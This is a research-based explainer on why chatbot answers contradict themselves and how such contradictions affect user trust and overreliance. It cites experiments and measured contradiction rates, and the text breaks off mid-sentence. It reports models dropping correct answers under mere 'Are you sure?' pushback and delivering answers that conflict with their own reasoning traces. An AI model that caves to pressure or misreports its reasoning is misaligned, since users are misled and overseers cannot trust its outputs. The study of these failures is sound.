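# Why self-contradictory AI answers are still trusted

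## What does it mean for an AI answer to contradict itself?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their answers usually read smoothly, but sometimes one part of an answer rules out another. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from ChatGPT answers collected for an experiment on how people use them. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, ChatGPT began with "yes", but later in the same paragraph it put Brazil's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million. Brazil's share is therefore about half, since two thirds would be about 287 million.

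The researchers had pushed the model towards this mistake. They wanted a right and a wrong answer to every question, so in the summer of 2024 they asked ChatGPT-4o why the wrong answer was correct. They report that asking only the question gave similar responses, and they also saw contradictions in unscripted use. In one session, when asked whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo, ChatGPT answered that it had, but listed two Games for each city in the same answer.

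Kim and colleagues define an inconsistency as a set of statements that cannot all be true at the same time, so it can take more than two statements to make a contradiction. In the Brazil answer, the "yes" means that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The answer also gives Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. These three claims cannot all be true, but any two of them can. The "yes" is compatible with Brazil having 213 million people if the continent has 300 million, and with the continent having 430 million if Brazil has 350 million.

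The "yes" is the main answer, the part of a response that directly answers the question. The population figures are part of the explanation, the supporting details that come with the main answer. Calling them an explanation implies nothing about how the model arrived at its "yes".

*Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. The incompatible claims must concern the same object, value or conclusion under the same conditions, and the answer must leave the conflict unresolved. When the technology news site Futurism asked the free version of ChatGPT 5.2 whether 2027 is next year, the reply began with a flat no, followed by an apology and the correct answer. Under the strict definition this is arguably not a contradiction, because the reply resolves the conflict, but a reader who stops after the first line still gets the wrong answer.

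When two statements contradict each other, at least one of them is false. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to find errors without looking anything up. The contradiction alone does not show which statement is false.

### What a contradiction is not

A model can also give different answers when someone repeats a question. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) describes two runs of Claude 4.7 on whether HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, makes a website safe. One answer listed two guarantees, encryption and validation of the domain. According to the other, HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both scored 9 or above for quality. Each answer was coherent on its own, so a person who asks once can't see the contradiction unless the interface shows several answers side by side.

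An answer can also conflict with a document that it draws on. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) lists this separately from faulty logic inside the answer and from factual error. A reader can spot a self-contradiction from the answer alone, but has to open the source to see that it was misreported.

The most important distinction is between contradiction and error, because an answer can be wrong throughout without contradicting itself. One question Kim and colleagues used was how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT started from the wrong board size and calculated from there. Nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers that the researchers prepared for their experiment contained no contradiction, so a reader checking only for internal consistency would have accepted them.

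### How much work a contradiction takes to see

Some contradictions are direct denials. "2027 is not next year" and "2027 is next year" differ by one word, and a reader only has to remember the first while reading the second to notice the contradiction. The contradiction in the Olympics answer is nearly as plain, because "more times" cannot be true if the count is two Games each.

Other contradictions only show up when the reader compares numbers or does a calculation. Another answer in the set from Kim and colleagues said that skin has a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The reader has to compare the two numbers and check the result against the opening claim. The Brazil answer is harder to check. The conflict isn't visible in the wording, so the reader has to remember "two thirds" from the question, find two populations in a paragraph, divide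 one by the other and see that the result is too small.

The contradictions that are hardest to spot depend on facts that the answer leaves out. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of long stories written by AI, gives an easy example in which a lady in nineteenth-century London pulls out her iPhone. The conflict exists only for readers who know roughly when iPhones appeared, but nearly everyone does. A conflict that depends on less familiar facts is much harder to see. A ChatGPT answer collected by Kim and colleagues affirmed that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, and later named the echidna as another mammal that does not. If it had said only that echidnas hatch from eggs, a reader would have needed to know that an echidna is a mammal to notice the contradiction.

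The amount of work matters because it affects whether readers detect a contradiction, meaning that they consciously notice it and can report it. Kim and colleagues expected most people to notice the contradictions in their material because the answers were under 180 words and needed no specialist knowledge. They warned that a contradiction might have little or no effect in a long or technical answer, where readers could easily miss it.

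### Why models produce them

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, written P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}). It then selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats. In ordinary generation, it doesn't go back and change earlier tokens.

This is a problem because chatbots usually give the answer before the explanation. When Kim and colleagues entered their questions into ChatGPT with no special instructions, the responses ranged from 48 to 213 words but generally followed this order. The model therefore had to produce "yes" or "no" before it had written any population figures. Brazil's population appears in a great many texts, so the model is likely to produce the right number even after a wrong opening.

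An opening "yes" also makes text that supports it more likely to follow. If this effect is stronger than the influence of the well-known fact, the model generates false details that fit the "yes", and the answer is wrong but consistent. Otherwise, the model generates the fact, and the answer contradicts itself. This is a plausible explanation of the Brazil case, though nobody has tested it on that answer. It would at least explain why only some wrong answers contradict themselves.

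Developers' instructions can make a model more likely to answer before it reasons. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested an interview-coaching tool built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt that told the model to set out the situation and the task before the action, all 100 answers were right. Jo then placed the same instruction inside the tool's own prompt of more than 60 lines, which included directives such as "Lead with specifics". The score fell to 0 out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. In a separate manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk.", worked through the problem, and ended by advising the user to drive.

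Jo attributes the failures to the order in which the answers gave their conclusion and reasoning. The manual test illustrates that mechanism well, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one question, one family of models, and two prompts that differed in many other ways. Most of the failures were also not contradictions. With the first profile, none of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so they were wrong throughout.

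### What changes when a model reasons first

Many current models work through a problem step by step in a reasoning trace before they answer. In principle, this removes the cause just described, because the model can do the division first and then choose between "yes" and "no".

A long reasoning trace does not prove that the model revised its answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted reasoning traces after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model generated an average of 760 more tokens of reasoning. An unchanged answer is not a fault if it was right to begin with.

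A model's delivered answer can also contradict its reasoning trace. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) put questions to several models, then challenged their answers over eight more rounds without offering new evidence. One question asked where tonsillar tissue is found. After a single "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B's trace returned to the correct option, C, but its delivered answer was D. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, about half of the first switches from a right to a wrong answer followed a trace that still reached the right one. With reasoning turned off, the share was 13% to 15%, but switches were more than twice as common. Reasoning made the model steadier overall, but readers who see only the final answer cannot detect when it conflicts with the trace.

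The problem depends more on when the model settles its answer than on where the answer appears on the page. Diffusion language models, a less common design, fill in text over several passes and need not work from left to right. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) reports that such a model can settle its final answer before it has finished the reasoning printed above it. In a test format with a marked slot for the answer, filling that slot later improved accuracy in all three models tested.

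### How often it happens

There seems to be no good current figure for how often chatbots contradict themselves when people ask ordinary questions in text. The closest measurement is PatternEval, a July 2026 test by Wang and colleagues. It has 2,415 questions about images and covers 25 models, each with reasoning ("thinking") on and off. The table shows the percentage of delivered answers flagged for contradiction for six of the models.

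| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.75% | 0.14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.18% | 0.44% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.42% | 0.17% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37% | 1.09% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 9.83% | 1.08% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 26.87% | 34.49% |

For GPT-5.5 this comes to roughly 18 answers without thinking and three with it. Thinking lowered the rate in most models but raised it in Kimi-K2.5 and the very small Qwen3.5-0.8B. The rate averaged 2.74% across all models and both modes.

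These numbers are better for ranking models than for estimating how often contradictions occur in daily use. Wang and colleagues chose questions to provoke failures, which should raise the rates, but their counting rule lowers them because it excludes contradictions inside reasoning that has leaked into the answer. The flags are also unreliable. Another language model assigned them, and when the researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on a separate set of responses, only about 54% of its contradiction flags were correct. That set contained many faulty responses, and the share of correct flags would normally be lower where real contradictions are rarer.

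Long texts give models more room to contradict themselves. In stories of about 9,000 words, Li, Guo and colleagues found an average of 0.09 consistency errors per story for GPT-5 with reasoning and 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The number of errors grew roughly in line with length. However, they studied only fiction, and their count includes lapses, such as shifts of tone, that are not contradictions in the sense used here.

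An older study by Mündler and colleagues reported a much higher figure, with contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences that ChatGPT produced in 2023. They had the model write a second sentence for the same place in the text and compared the two. For example, one sentence gave the computer scientist William T. Freeman a birth date in August 1955, and the alternative gave 1960. No user would have seen both, so the 17.7% measures how unstable the model's claims were at the time, not how often a single answer contradicted itself.

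### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Trust is a person's reported willingness to believe or depend on an answer or a system. Before their experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. One participant who had noticed inconsistencies said, "I don't trust it as much." This remark expresses lower trust in the chatbot, but it doesn't show what the participant did next.

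Reliance means adopting the system's answer as one's own, and overreliance means doing so when the answer is wrong. In those sessions, ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 cases, and the participant's final answer agreed with it in 33 of them. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and the participant's final answer agreed with it in nine.

Trusting a chatbot is different from relying on it. Someone may distrust a chatbot but submit its answer anyway because they have no better one, or trust it and still check. Researchers usually measure reliance by whether the person's final answer matches the system's main answer, and this can miss reliance when the system contradicts itself. A person who reads the Brazil answer and submits "yes" has overrelied, but one who divides 213 by 430 and submits "no" counts as not having relied on the chatbot, even though both numbers came from it.

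## How much does a contradiction lower trust in practice?

In the experiment for which Kim and colleagues collected the Brazil answer, people adopted wrong AI answers 69.7% of the time when the answer contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. A contradiction seems to lower reliance, but most people still went along with the wrong answer. The experiment can't show how many of them missed the contradiction and how many noticed it but adopted the answer anyway, because the researchers didn't ask whether they had noticed it.

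### Watching 16 people use ChatGPT

Kim and colleagues held think-aloud sessions in June 2024 to find out which features of an answer people respond to. The 16 participants ranged from near-novices to self-described experts, and each had three questions to answer. They could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked and open any sources it gave, but couldn't run their own web searches.

People who noticed a contradiction often questioned ChatGPT further to resolve it. One participant wanted to know whether Tesla's first car came out before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the change, checked individual facts over three more rounds and reached the right answer. This conflict was between two messages, and the researchers grouped such cases with contradictions inside a single answer. The participant who remarked "I don't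 trust it as much" also acted on that doubt by submitting a different answer from ChatGPT's.

Other participants lost confidence without changing their answers. In the second half of each session, the researchers had people repeat the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. Confidence fell in 8 of 47 cases, and one of the reasons people gave was that they had seen ChatGPT change its answer. Only three answers changed in the second half, and confidence in those held steady or rose slightly.

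### The experiment with 308 people

Sixteen people are too few to measure the size of an effect, so Kim and colleagues followed up with a preregistered experiment, registering their analysis plan before they collected data. In August 2024, 308 adults in the United States answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. For each question they saw one response from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose text came from ChatGPT. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half came with an explanation, and half came with three links to sources. Participants weren't told whether an answer was right, but the instructions warned them that Theta's responses might be "inaccurate, incomplete, and inconsistent".

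Explanations made people more likely to adopt an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Among answers without links, an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Without links or an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, probably because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly without help, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed. Some of the agreement in this experiment therefore doesn't reflect reliance on the AI.

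When a wrong answer came with an explanation, participants adopted it in 384 of 461 cases (83.3%) if the explanation was consistent and in 108 of 155 cases (69.7%) if it was contradictory. Each question had only two possible answers, so everyone who rejected a wrong answer gave the right one. Accuracy was therefore 16.7% with consistent explanations and 30.3% with contradictory ones. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.59 for consistent explanations and 5.13 for contradictory ones.

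It is less clear whether a contradictory explanation makes people rely less on a wrong answer than no explanation does. Kim and colleagues report less overreliance with contradictory explanations. Averaged across their results with and without links, agreement with wrong answers was 73.2% when there was no explanation and 3.5 percentage points lower when the explanation was contradictory. A rough calculation, which treats every response as independent, puts the margin of error for that gap at about 8 points either way. The safer reading is that a contradiction cancels the boost an explanation gives to a wrong answer. There is no good evidence that it lowers reliance below the level for an answer with no explanation.

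The justification ratings fell much less. Wrong answers with no explanation averaged about 3.4, while wrong answers with explanations that contradicted them averaged 5.13. People apparently thought a contradictory explanation supported an answer far better than no explanation did.

Contradictions also had no detectable effect on how carefully people checked. Neither the time spent on the question nor the rate of clicking on links differed significantly between wrong answers with a consistent explanation, a contradictory explanation and no explanation. In the think-aloud sessions, by contrast, people who saw a contradiction kept investigating. Participants in the experiment couldn't get a reply from Theta, which removed one obvious way to investigate, and many may not have seen the contradiction.

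Most participants never clicked on a source link. Of the 308, 189 never did, while 45 clicked in all four of the tasks that offered links. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly in 37.0% of responses where they had clicked and 24.2% where they had not. People chose whether to click, so part of that gap may come from differences between those who clicked and those who didn't. Even after clicking, they stuck with the wrong answer nearly two thirds of the time. People can catch a contradiction without clicking, but they have to read the explanation closely.

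The participants' comments give a rough idea of how many noticed a contradiction. Asked at the end why they had ever disagreed with Theta, 19 people mentioned contradictory responses. One had worked out that Brazil's share was "closer to 50%". Everyone saw two wrong answers with explanations, so if those questions were chosen at random, about 140 people should have seen at least one contradiction, and 19 is about one in seven of them. The true number who noticed is probably higher, since the question asked for only a few sentences and didn't mention contradictions.

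### Only three questions had contradictions

When Kim and colleagues reviewed their finished material, they found unplanned contradictions in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. They therefore compared three questions with nine different ones. If people already doubted that skin contains more water than the lungs, for example, they would have rejected that answer more often even with a consistent explanation. A cleaner test would show two groups the same wrong answer and give only one group the contradictory figures.

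The three answers also handle their contradictions differently. The Brazil answer repeats its false claim at the end. The answer about skin and lungs includes the excuse that the 83% for lungs is relative to their tissue composition and that skin still comes out ahead overall. The answer about mammals ends by saying that all mammals other than monotremes (the egg-laying group that includes the platypus and the echidna) give birth to live young, which is true but doesn't answer the question. A reader who noticed the conflict in either of the last two answers could take the extra wording as a resolution. The published averages combine all three questions, so they can't show whether the plain conflict of numbers in the Brazil answer put more people off.

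All three contradictions were in explanations for wrong answers, so the experiment didn't measure how many people would reject a right answer because its explanation contradicted itself.

### Early evidence from fact-checking

A smaller experiment had already found that readers use contradictions to catch errors. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, 16 in each of five conditions, to judge whether claims were true. Some read explanations from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. When the explanation reached the wrong verdict, its readers were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who judged the same claims without help.

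The researchers then read the reasons people gave for correctly disagreeing with a wrong explanation. In 40.7% of these cases, the reason was a contradiction. For instance, one claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A participant wrote that the explanation "sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim."

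Multiplying the two percentages (0.35 × 0.407) suggests that people caught about 14% of wrong explanations because of a contradiction. Some of the other 86% were presumably consistent, so people didn't necessarily miss a contradiction in each of them.

Another group saw Wikipedia passages along with the explanation. When readers in that group correctly rejected a wrong explanation, only 15.9% of those decisions were based on contradictions, and most of the rest were based on the passages. Readers seem to rely on contradictions most when they have little else to check against. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but this finding depends more on what information readers have than on which model wrote the text.

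### Contradictions inserted on purpose

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, inserted contradictions into AI reasoning and asked readers whether they had noticed an error. They used 400 everyday moral scenes, each consisting of a picture and a short description. GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, wrote step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour in each scene was acceptable, ending in a verdict. The researchers checked that the reasoning was free of errors and then introduced errors into some of it. To create a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence that mattered for the verdict so that it denied its original point and contradicted an earlier sentence. In other scenes, they removed a necessary step or added an invented detail.

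Each of 800 crowdworkers in the United States saw one scene with one piece of reasoning. They then answered three questions in a fixed order: whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. They answered the last two on scales from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Flagged an error | Agreement with verdict | Trust |
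|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

A contradiction lowered average trust by 0.90 points, or 15% of the scale's range. Even clean reasoning scored below the midpoint of 4. An invented detail lowered trust slightly more than a contradiction, and people flagged it about as often. Missing steps lowered trust less, and people flagged them much less often.

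Of the people who read clean reasoning, 15.5% reported an error where there was none. Some people in the contradiction group would presumably have done the same whatever they read. If 15.5% of them reported an error for unrelated reasons, about 63% reported one because of the contradiction. This is still an estimate, because people could answer "yes" without pointing to the wrong sentence.

The fixed order of the questions probably increased both effects. People who are asked directly about errors are more likely to look for them, so readers who weren't asked would probably find fewer. Someone who has just reported an error may also feel obliged to give a low trust rating. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues went straight to the question of which answer was right, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

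### First noticing, then acting

The results from Park and colleagues suggest an explanation in two steps. A reader first has to notice the contradiction, and then has to let it change their opinion of the answer. Average trust depends on both:

average trust = (share who notice × their trust) + (share who miss it × their trust)

Across all three kinds of error, people who flagged one gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for clean reasoning. For contradictions, the shares were 69% and 31%:

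0.69 × 1.99 + 0.31 × 3.12 = 2.34

The observed average was 2.33. The same calculation for agreement uses 3.30 for people who flagged an error and 4.08 for those who missed it. It gives 3.54, compared with the observed 3.52.

The close match is mostly to be expected, because an average over two groups always equals the weighted sum of the groups' averages. If all the numbers came from the same people, the formula couldn't fail. It could have failed here only because 1.99 and 3.12 are averages across all three kinds of error, and the averages for contradictions alone might have been different. The formula fits the other errors less well, giving 2.68 for missing steps, where the observed average was 2.86, and 2.37 for invented details, where it was 2.22.

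The formula still shows how a contradiction can greatly lower trust among the people who notice it but have little effect on the average. If only 30% of readers noticed the contradiction and trust in each group stayed the same, average trust would be 2.78, which is 0.45 below the average for clean reasoning. That is half the drop Park and colleagues observed, even though trust among the people who noticed would be just as low.

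The same reasoning can be applied to the answers from Kim and colleagues, where the share who noticed is unknown. Assume that people who missed a contradiction adopted the wrong answer as often as people who read a consistent explanation, which was 83.3% of the time. If *n* is the share who noticed and *a* is the share of those people who adopted the answer anyway, then:

69.7% = *n* × *a* + (1 − *n*) × 83.3%

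The drop from 83.3% to 69.7% fits many combinations of how many people noticed the contradiction and how many of those rejected the answer. If everyone who noticed rejected the answer, only 16% noticed. If half noticed, 56% of them still adopted the wrong answer. If 69% noticed, as in the study by Park and colleagues, 64% of them adopted it anyway. So people may rarely notice contradictions, or they may often notice them and adopt the answer anyway. Making contradictions easier to spot would help a lot in the first case and much less in the second.

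### Does noticing cause the loss of trust?

The gap between 3.12 and 1.99 may overstate how much noticing a contradiction lowers trust, because Park and colleagues did not decide who would notice an error. People who already distrust AI, or who dislike a particular verdict, may look harder for faults and report more of them, so low trust may be partly a cause of the reports.

The results contain direct evidence of this. Each scene came from a dataset that labels it with the consensus of human annotators, and half of the verdicts matched that label. The table uses "right" for verdicts that matched and "wrong" for the rest.

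| Verdict | Reasoning | Flagged an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Clean | 4% | 5.86 | 4.45 |
| Right | Contradiction | 55% | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| Wrong | Clean | 27% | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| Wrong | Contradiction | 82% | 2.45 | 1.55 |

When reasoning that had been checked and found free of errors led to a wrong verdict, 27% of readers still reported an error in it, compared with 4% when the verdict was right. Many people evidently treated a verdict they rejected as proof that the reasoning was flawed.

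Most of the people who flagged an error in the contradictory reasoning had seen a wrong verdict, and that alone would make their average trust rating lower than that of people who didn't flag one. Suppose noticing the error had no effect, so that everyone who saw a right verdict gave a rating of 3.10 and everyone who saw a wrong one gave 1.55. Those who flagged an error would then average about 2.2 and those who didn't about 2.7, a gap of 0.5. Park and colleagues reported a gap of 1.13 for all errors together, so differences between verdicts could plausibly account for almost half of it. A general distrust of AI could account for some of the rest.

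The comparison between clean and contradictory reasoning is more reliable because the researchers controlled which text people read. The contradiction lowered trust by 1.35 points when the verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, it lowered trust by only 0.42 points and hardly changed agreement, because people who already rejected the verdict had little trust left to lose. The average drop of 0.90 points therefore understates the effect on people who were otherwise inclined to believe the system.

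Those people matter most for overreliance. On a moral question, readers can often judge the verdict for themselves and discount a bad one. But few participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could tell that Theta's answer was wrong, so a wrong answer probably looked to them much as a right verdict looked to the crowdworkers.

A small study of students has the same problem of cause and effect. In *User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, 31 graduate students worked on verbal reasoning problems with help from a chatbot whose replies the researchers secretly controlled. Students who noticed more inconsistency also reported more damage to their trust, with a correlation of 0.617, where 1 is a perfect match. Both measures came from a survey after the task, so students who disliked the chatbot may have rated it poorly on everything. The researchers also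 varied only the style of the replies, making some long, unstructured or ambiguous, and planted no contradictory facts. The students' accuracy on the problems was unrelated to how much trust they had lost, so here too, people could lose trust in a system without any visible change in how well they did with it.

### Confident wording reduces detection

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning at random. They added words like "might" and "perhaps" to some versions and words like "definitely" and "clearly" to others, and left the rest unchanged. Readers flagged an error in 50.4% of the hedged versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones.

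These percentages appear to include reasoning without errors, because the average for the three kinds of error alone was about 58%, higher than the figure for any tone. Some of the drop may therefore be fewer false alarms. The effect was also strongest for missing steps, so confident wording may hide a contradiction less than the ten-point difference suggests.

If noticing an error lowers trust, then a tone that makes people notice fewer errors should raise it a little. People who flagged an error reported trust 1.13 points lower than people who missed it, so a fall of ten percentage points in detection should raise average trust by about 0.11. Trust was 2.56 for hedged wording and 2.70 for confident wording, a difference of 0.14. That fits the two-step account, but the difference is much too small to distinguish from chance with 800 people, and Park and colleagues report no effect of tone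 on trust. Confident wording could also affect trust directly, whether or not it hides errors.

In an experiment on fallacious arguments, a small drop in people's ability to spot the fallacies again made little difference to their average opinion. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) reports that people found arguments more convincing when they had detected no fallacy in them. When a language model rewrote the arguments in emotional terms, readers' accuracy at spotting fallacies fell by 5.5% relative to the originals, but they rated the arguments only slightly more convincing.

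### Other kinds of conflicting text

Few experiments have directly tested contradictions in AI answers, but some recent ones have tested other kinds of conflicting text. The closest, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), made the conflict deliberate and easy to see. It gave high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers. The participants could follow an explanation but not solve the problems themselves. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

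People accepted 66.0% of answers when the explanation argued only for the answer. When it argued both for and against, they accepted 57.3%, the same share as when they saw the answer alone. Arguing both sides lowered acceptance of wrong answers from about 58% to 47%, and acceptance of right answers by less, from 75% to 68%. The overall drop resembles the result from Kim and colleagues, where a contradiction lowered agreement to roughly the level of an answer without an explanation.

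With 25 people in each condition, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Two labelled lists of arguments also make a conflict easier to notice than a figure in the middle of a paragraph that undermines the first sentence. Palod and colleagues had therefore largely done the noticing step for people, who still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

A flaw in an explanation may not affect trust when people have nothing to compare it with. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people tended to trust a model's responses whatever kind of explanation came with them, but false explanations lowered trust when participants ranked several responses side by side. The flaws were not contradictions as such, but the result suggests that an explanation can be false without looking suspicious on its own.

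Visible signs of doubt can have opposite effects on different readers. *ReTrace* (2025) tested ways of displaying a model's reasoning trace, including the points where the model checked or questioned its own work. Some participants became more doubtful when they saw repeated checks and hesitations. Most of the others said they trusted the model more, because they better understood how it had reached its answer. The study was small and its questions were easy, with at least 16 of 18 judgements correct under every display. Strictly speaking, a trace that raises a doubt and then settles it also isn't contradictory, but a reader who skims it may find it hard to tell whether the model has corrected or contradicted itself.

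## How much should a contradiction lower trust?

A reader who notices a contradiction knows that at least one statement in the answer is false. How much trust they should withdraw depends on whether they were trusting a particular statement, the main answer, or the system that produced it. This doesn't apply to a reader who missed the contradiction, because they have no new evidence to weigh.

Probability theory limits how far a reader can trust the statements themselves. If *n* statements cannot all be true, at least one must be false, so their probabilities can add up to at most *n* − 1. For two statements the limit is 100%, so they cannot both be more than 50% likely. The Brazil answer contains three statements that cannot all be true, the "yes" and the population figures of 213 million and 430 million. Their probabilities can add up to at most 200%, so a reader who is 95% sure of each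 figure can be at most 10% sure of the "yes".

A contradiction undermines the main answer only if that answer depends on the conflicting statements. Kim and colleagues also prepared a correct answer to the Brazil question, which gave South America's population as 440 million instead of 430 million. The two figures would contradict each other in a single answer, but "no" would still be correct, because Brazil's share is 48% with the first figure and 49.5% with the second.

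One contradiction may tell readers a lot or a little about the answers they have not seen yet, depending on what they already know about the chatbot. In the image-question test by Wang and colleagues, contradictions were about 190 times as common in Qwen3.5-0.8B without thinking as in GPT-5.5 with thinking, and the two models got 25% and 75% of the questions right, respectively. A reader could therefore reasonably take a contradiction from an unfamiliar chatbot as a sign of a weak model, but would learn much less from it if they already knew the chatbot's record. The rate of contradictions is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. Turning on thinking in Kimi-K2.5 raised its accuracy from 61% to 67%, although contradictions became more common.

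### Bayes' rule with an example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A reader who is 80% sure of an answer gives it odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. After the reader notices a contradiction, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (how often right answers contain a contradiction ÷ how often wrong answers do)

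If contradictions were equally common in right and wrong answers, the fraction would be 1 and the reader should not change their mind.

To illustrate the calculation, we can use the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which 3 of 12 wrong answers and 0 of 12 right ones contained contradictions. Twelve right answers are far too few to show that right answers never contain contradictions, so we can't treat a single contradiction as proof that an answer is wrong. A common correction adds one to each count and two to each total, which gives 4/14 for wrong answers and 1/14 for right ones. By this estimate, a contradiction is four times as likely in a wrong answer, so finding one should divide the odds that the answer is right by four.

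| Confidence before | Odds before | Odds after | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 4.75 to 1 | 83% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 24.75 to 1 | 96% |

The same contradiction should leave one reader undecided and another still fairly sure, because the second had better reasons to trust the answer beforehand. Finding no contradiction should change a reader's confidence much less. On these numbers, 13/14 of right answers and 10/14 of wrong ones are consistent, so consistency multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.3, raising 80% confidence to 84%.

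This example only illustrates the method. If contradictions were unrelated to correctness, three scattered at random among 24 answers would all land in wrong answers about 11% of the time. The choice of correction is also partly a matter of judgment. Adding a half to each count and one to each total is just as defensible, and it makes a contradiction seven times as likely in a wrong answer as in a right one. The reader who was 80% sure would then be only 36% sure.

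Another problem is that ChatGPT wrote the experiment's answers to order. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes a case in which a model had to reach a wrong answer chosen for it. The model correctly worked out 18, then arbitrarily changed the calculation to produce 36. A model that is simply mistaken doesn't have to reach a set answer, so contradictions may be rarer in ordinary wrong answers. Kim and colleagues don't report how many contradictions ChatGPT produced when they asked it the plain question.

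The test by Wang and colleagues gives some support for lowering trust when an answer contradicts itself. Among the longest sixth of responses written with thinking on, about 52% of wrong answers and 22% of right ones had at least one of four faults, a ratio of roughly 2.4. But contradiction was the rarest of the four, so the ratio for contradictions alone could be quite different.

### When the details settle the question

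The calculation above uses only the fact that a contradiction exists. A reader who also considers the content of the statements can often do better. Brazil's 213 million is 49.5% of 430 million, and Brazil would need about 74 million more people for the "yes" to be right. Population figures for whole countries are rarely wrong by that much, so the reader should be fairly confident that the answer is "no" rather than unsure. The details refute the main answers about skin and lungs and about mammals in the same way.

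When a model's details contradict its main answer, there are two reasons to believe the details, even though the same model wrote both. The details are often well-known facts. Also, a model that opens with "yes" tends to continue with text that supports it, so a figure that undermines the "yes" appeared despite that tendency. People give extra weight to a witness's admission for a similar reason. This is a rule of thumb, and a model can also give the right answer first and then make a mistake in the explanation.

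Sometimes the text gives no reason to prefer either statement. For example, ChatGPT gave both 2008 and 2006 as the date of Tesla's first car. Dropbox dates from 2007, so whether the car came before Dropbox depended on which year was right. Someone with no other information can't work out which is right and has to look it up. Both years have some basis, because Tesla unveiled the car in 2006 and began delivering it in 2008.

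### Does agreement show that something is true?

If a contradiction should lower trust, perhaps agreement should raise it. Philosophers have debated this question in terms of coherence, which is roughly how well a set of statements fits together. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, an encyclopedia entry on the debate, starts from a 1946 argument by C. I. Lewis about unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. False witnesses could have told many different stories, so they would be unlikely to all tell the same one. Their agreement therefore makes the story probable even if no single witness is very credible.

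Laurence BonJour claimed that agreement between witnesses can make their reports credible even if the witnesses have no credibility individually. This conflicts with the odds form of Bayes' rule. If each witness's report depends only on what really happened, the effects of the reports on the odds multiply, so two reports that would each multiply the odds by 4 together multiply them by 16. A report with no credibility multiplies the odds by 1, so any number of such reports leaves the odds unchanged, even if they all agree. Michael Huemer, who published an early version of this argument, has since rejected it because he thinks it defines independence wrongly.

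Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, showed that greater coherence need not make a set of statements more likely to be true, even when the sources are independent and equally reliable. Their formula for the probability that every statement is true, once the sources have reported them, is:

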